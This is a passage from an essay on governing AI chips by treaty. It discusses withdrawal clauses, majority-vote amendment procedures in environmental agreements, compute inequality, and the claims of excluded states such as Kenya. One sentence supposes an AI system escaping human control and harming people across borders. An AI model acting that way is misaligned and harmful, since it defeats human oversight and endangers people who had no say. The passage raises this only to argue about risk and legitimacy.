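Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, note that a state may leave the Montreal Protocol only after four years as a party. Most countries joined decades ago, so this rarely matters now, but a state must also give a year's notice, which still matters. If a government had objected to the 2018 adjustment and given notice on 9 November, the day the parties adopted it, its withdrawal would have taken effect in November 2019. The adjustment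 took effect on 21 June 2019, so the state would still have been bound by it for more than four months.

Powerful states do use withdrawal clauses. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the notice. Leaving the Montreal Protocol is harder because, unlike the Paris Agreement, it bans trade with non-members in one group of chemicals, but a country could survive the loss of that trade.

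A chip regime would have to decide what happens to the accelerators of a state that leaves, and none of the choices is attractive:

- If the accelerators stop when their last update expires, the state loses hardware that may have cost it many billions of dollars. Few governments could afford to leave, so the right to do so would give an outvoted state little protection.
- If the regime unlocks them, the state leaves with a stock of unrestricted chips. Any member with a large stock could then threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote.
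- If they keep the ruleset that applied before the disputed vote, leaving has the same effect as opting out of that one change.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state to give up or disable its larger clusters before leaving. A fairer version might pay the owners for the hardware. This would preserve a real choice to leave without releasing dangerous computing power, but if the United States left, the other members might have to raise an enormous sum at short notice.

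Timing would also be a problem. If leaving required a year's notice and updates reached every chip within three months, an outvoted state would have to follow the new rule for at least nine months before it could leave. Arms-control treaties often allow a quicker exit. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A similar clause would reassure governments that fear for their security, but it would help them most when the other members most wanted them to stay.

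### A rare kind of clause

Governments seldom agree to let a majority bind them to changes in an environmental treaty. Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015 and found amendment procedures in 335 of them. They counted 491 procedures in all, because many treaties have a separate one for their annexes. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée has described an "almost infinite range of variations" in these rules, which Bélanger and Morin grouped into four types.

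| Type | How it works | Procedures | Median number of parties in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Nothing changes until every party agrees | 166 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Every party can block a change, and a party can stay outside one that passes | 100 | 13 |
| Soft majority | A majority can pass a change, but a party can stay outside it | 193 | 38 |
| Hard majority | A majority can pass a change, and no party can stay in the treaty without it | 30 | 30 |

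Of the 30 hard-majority procedures, 14 treat a state that does not accept the change as having left the treaty. The other 16 can bind a state that neither agrees nor leaves. Two other procedures were too unclear to classify.

Most of the 16 procedures allow only minor changes. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for example, two thirds of the parties can bind the rest only if the amendment creates no new obligations. A few procedures allow more serious changes, including those in the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty and in the Abidjan Convention, which protects the coasts of West and Central Africa. Bélanger and Morin found that the parties had never used these stronger procedures.

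Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol seems to belong among the 16, since a majority can adopt an adjustment that binds everyone without ratification. Bélanger and Morin do not say how they classified it. Only four of the procedures they counted let a majority bind everyone without a further round of acceptance, and all four apply only to annexes, whereas most adjustments change the Protocol's main text. They therefore probably either counted Article 2(9) as a procedure for annexes or left it out because the treaty distinguishes adjustments from amendments.

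The difference affects how to read their conclusion that such procedures generally concern minor matters or go unused. If Article 2(9) counts, it is a major exception, since adjustments have ended the use of whole groups of chemicals. But no majority has yet used it to bind an unwilling state, which weakens the exception.

Powerful states appear to prefer vetoes. Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to have hard vetoes and less likely to have hard majorities. China's treaties more often have soft majorities, partly because China has joined fewer small agreements, where vetoes are common. These are correlations, and Bélanger and Morin leave the question of whether power explains them to later research.

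Their measure of inequality suggests that a chip regime would be far from the usual conditions for majority rule. They take the richest party's share of the members' total GDP and subtract the share it would have if all were equal. The result is 0.30 or less for three quarters of the treaties with any kind of majority procedure. The same calculation using CFC consumption gives roughly 0.28 for the ozone parties in the late 1980s, when the United States used about 30 per cent of their CFCs. Using AI compute, it would give about 0.70 for a regime of 66 members in which the United States had 72 per cent.

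None of this makes binding votes wrong. Powerful states may choose vetoes because they can get them, so their choice is weak evidence of what is fair. Opt-outs also disadvantage the states that accept a change. Bélanger and Morin suggest counting the pairs of members that share a rule. In a regime of 66 members, if 22 stayed outside a lower training cap, only 946 of the 2,145 pairs, or 44 per cent, would share it.

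### States without a vote

The case for consent looks weaker to a country that an agreement affects but that isn't asked to agree to it. Guzman gives the example of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, whose members all consent to its practices while the countries that pay more for oil have no say. An agreement between the United States and China on training caps would have the same defect, because Kenya and Brazil would have to live with the level of risk that the two had chosen.

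Some of that risk would cross borders. An AI system that escaped human control, or that helped someone create a dangerous virus, could harm people thousands of kilometres from the nearest large data centre. Poorer countries might suffer more because they have fewer hospitals and weaker defences against cyberattacks. They cannot vote on the American export rules or on how much risk the leading AI companies take.

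Being affected by a decision can't be enough to give a state a vote on it. American interest rates affect almost every country, and hardly anyone thinks all of them should vote on the rates. A state's claim to a vote is stronger where the possible harm is catastrophic and the state can do little to protect itself, and stronger still where the rules operate inside its territory. If an AI chip in Nairobi enforced rules written by the United States and China, Kenya would be following their law on its own territory. A contract with the chip's seller would not make up for Kenya's lack of a vote.

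Consultation is a weaker remedy than a vote. In *From Consent to Consultation*, Krisch (2013) finds that international law is still largely based on consent, but that governments increasingly work through informal and exclusive groups. In his account, representation and consultation partly make up for the smaller role of consent. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does something similar by letting members outside the Executive Council recommend amendments and attend review conferences. Consultation would help these members more if the Council had to publish its evidence and answer their objections, though it could still change nothing in response.

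A two-power agreement would therefore have to justify itself mainly by its outcomes. *New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*, which draws on Bodansky's work, identifies source, procedure and outcomes as three possible grounds for an institution's authority, and calls outcomes the vaguest. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge outcomes for AI, because the Council would control much of the evidence about how close the world had come to an accident.

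Exclusion may also weaken a regime in practice. Bodansky quotes Mohamed Haron, who argued in 1988 that the Antarctic treaty system would survive only if a wide range of states accepted it as legitimate. The ozone negotiators had a pressing reason to include India and China, whose growing use of CFCs could have cancelled everyone else's cuts. Most chip-poor states have less power to disrupt a chip regime because they cannot make advanced accelerators, but they could still buy older chips that lack the mechanism or let a foreign company hide a cluster on their territory.

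An outvoted United States would have had a vote, a share in a class majority and a right to leave, none of which an excluded Kenya would have had. If the United States can veto a lower cap, it decides how much risk Kenyans must bear, and they have never agreed to any procedure that gives it that power. An American official might object that a lower cap would stop American companies from doing something they already do, while excluding Kenya would take nothing away from it, but this overlooks the fact that the existing cap was also chosen.
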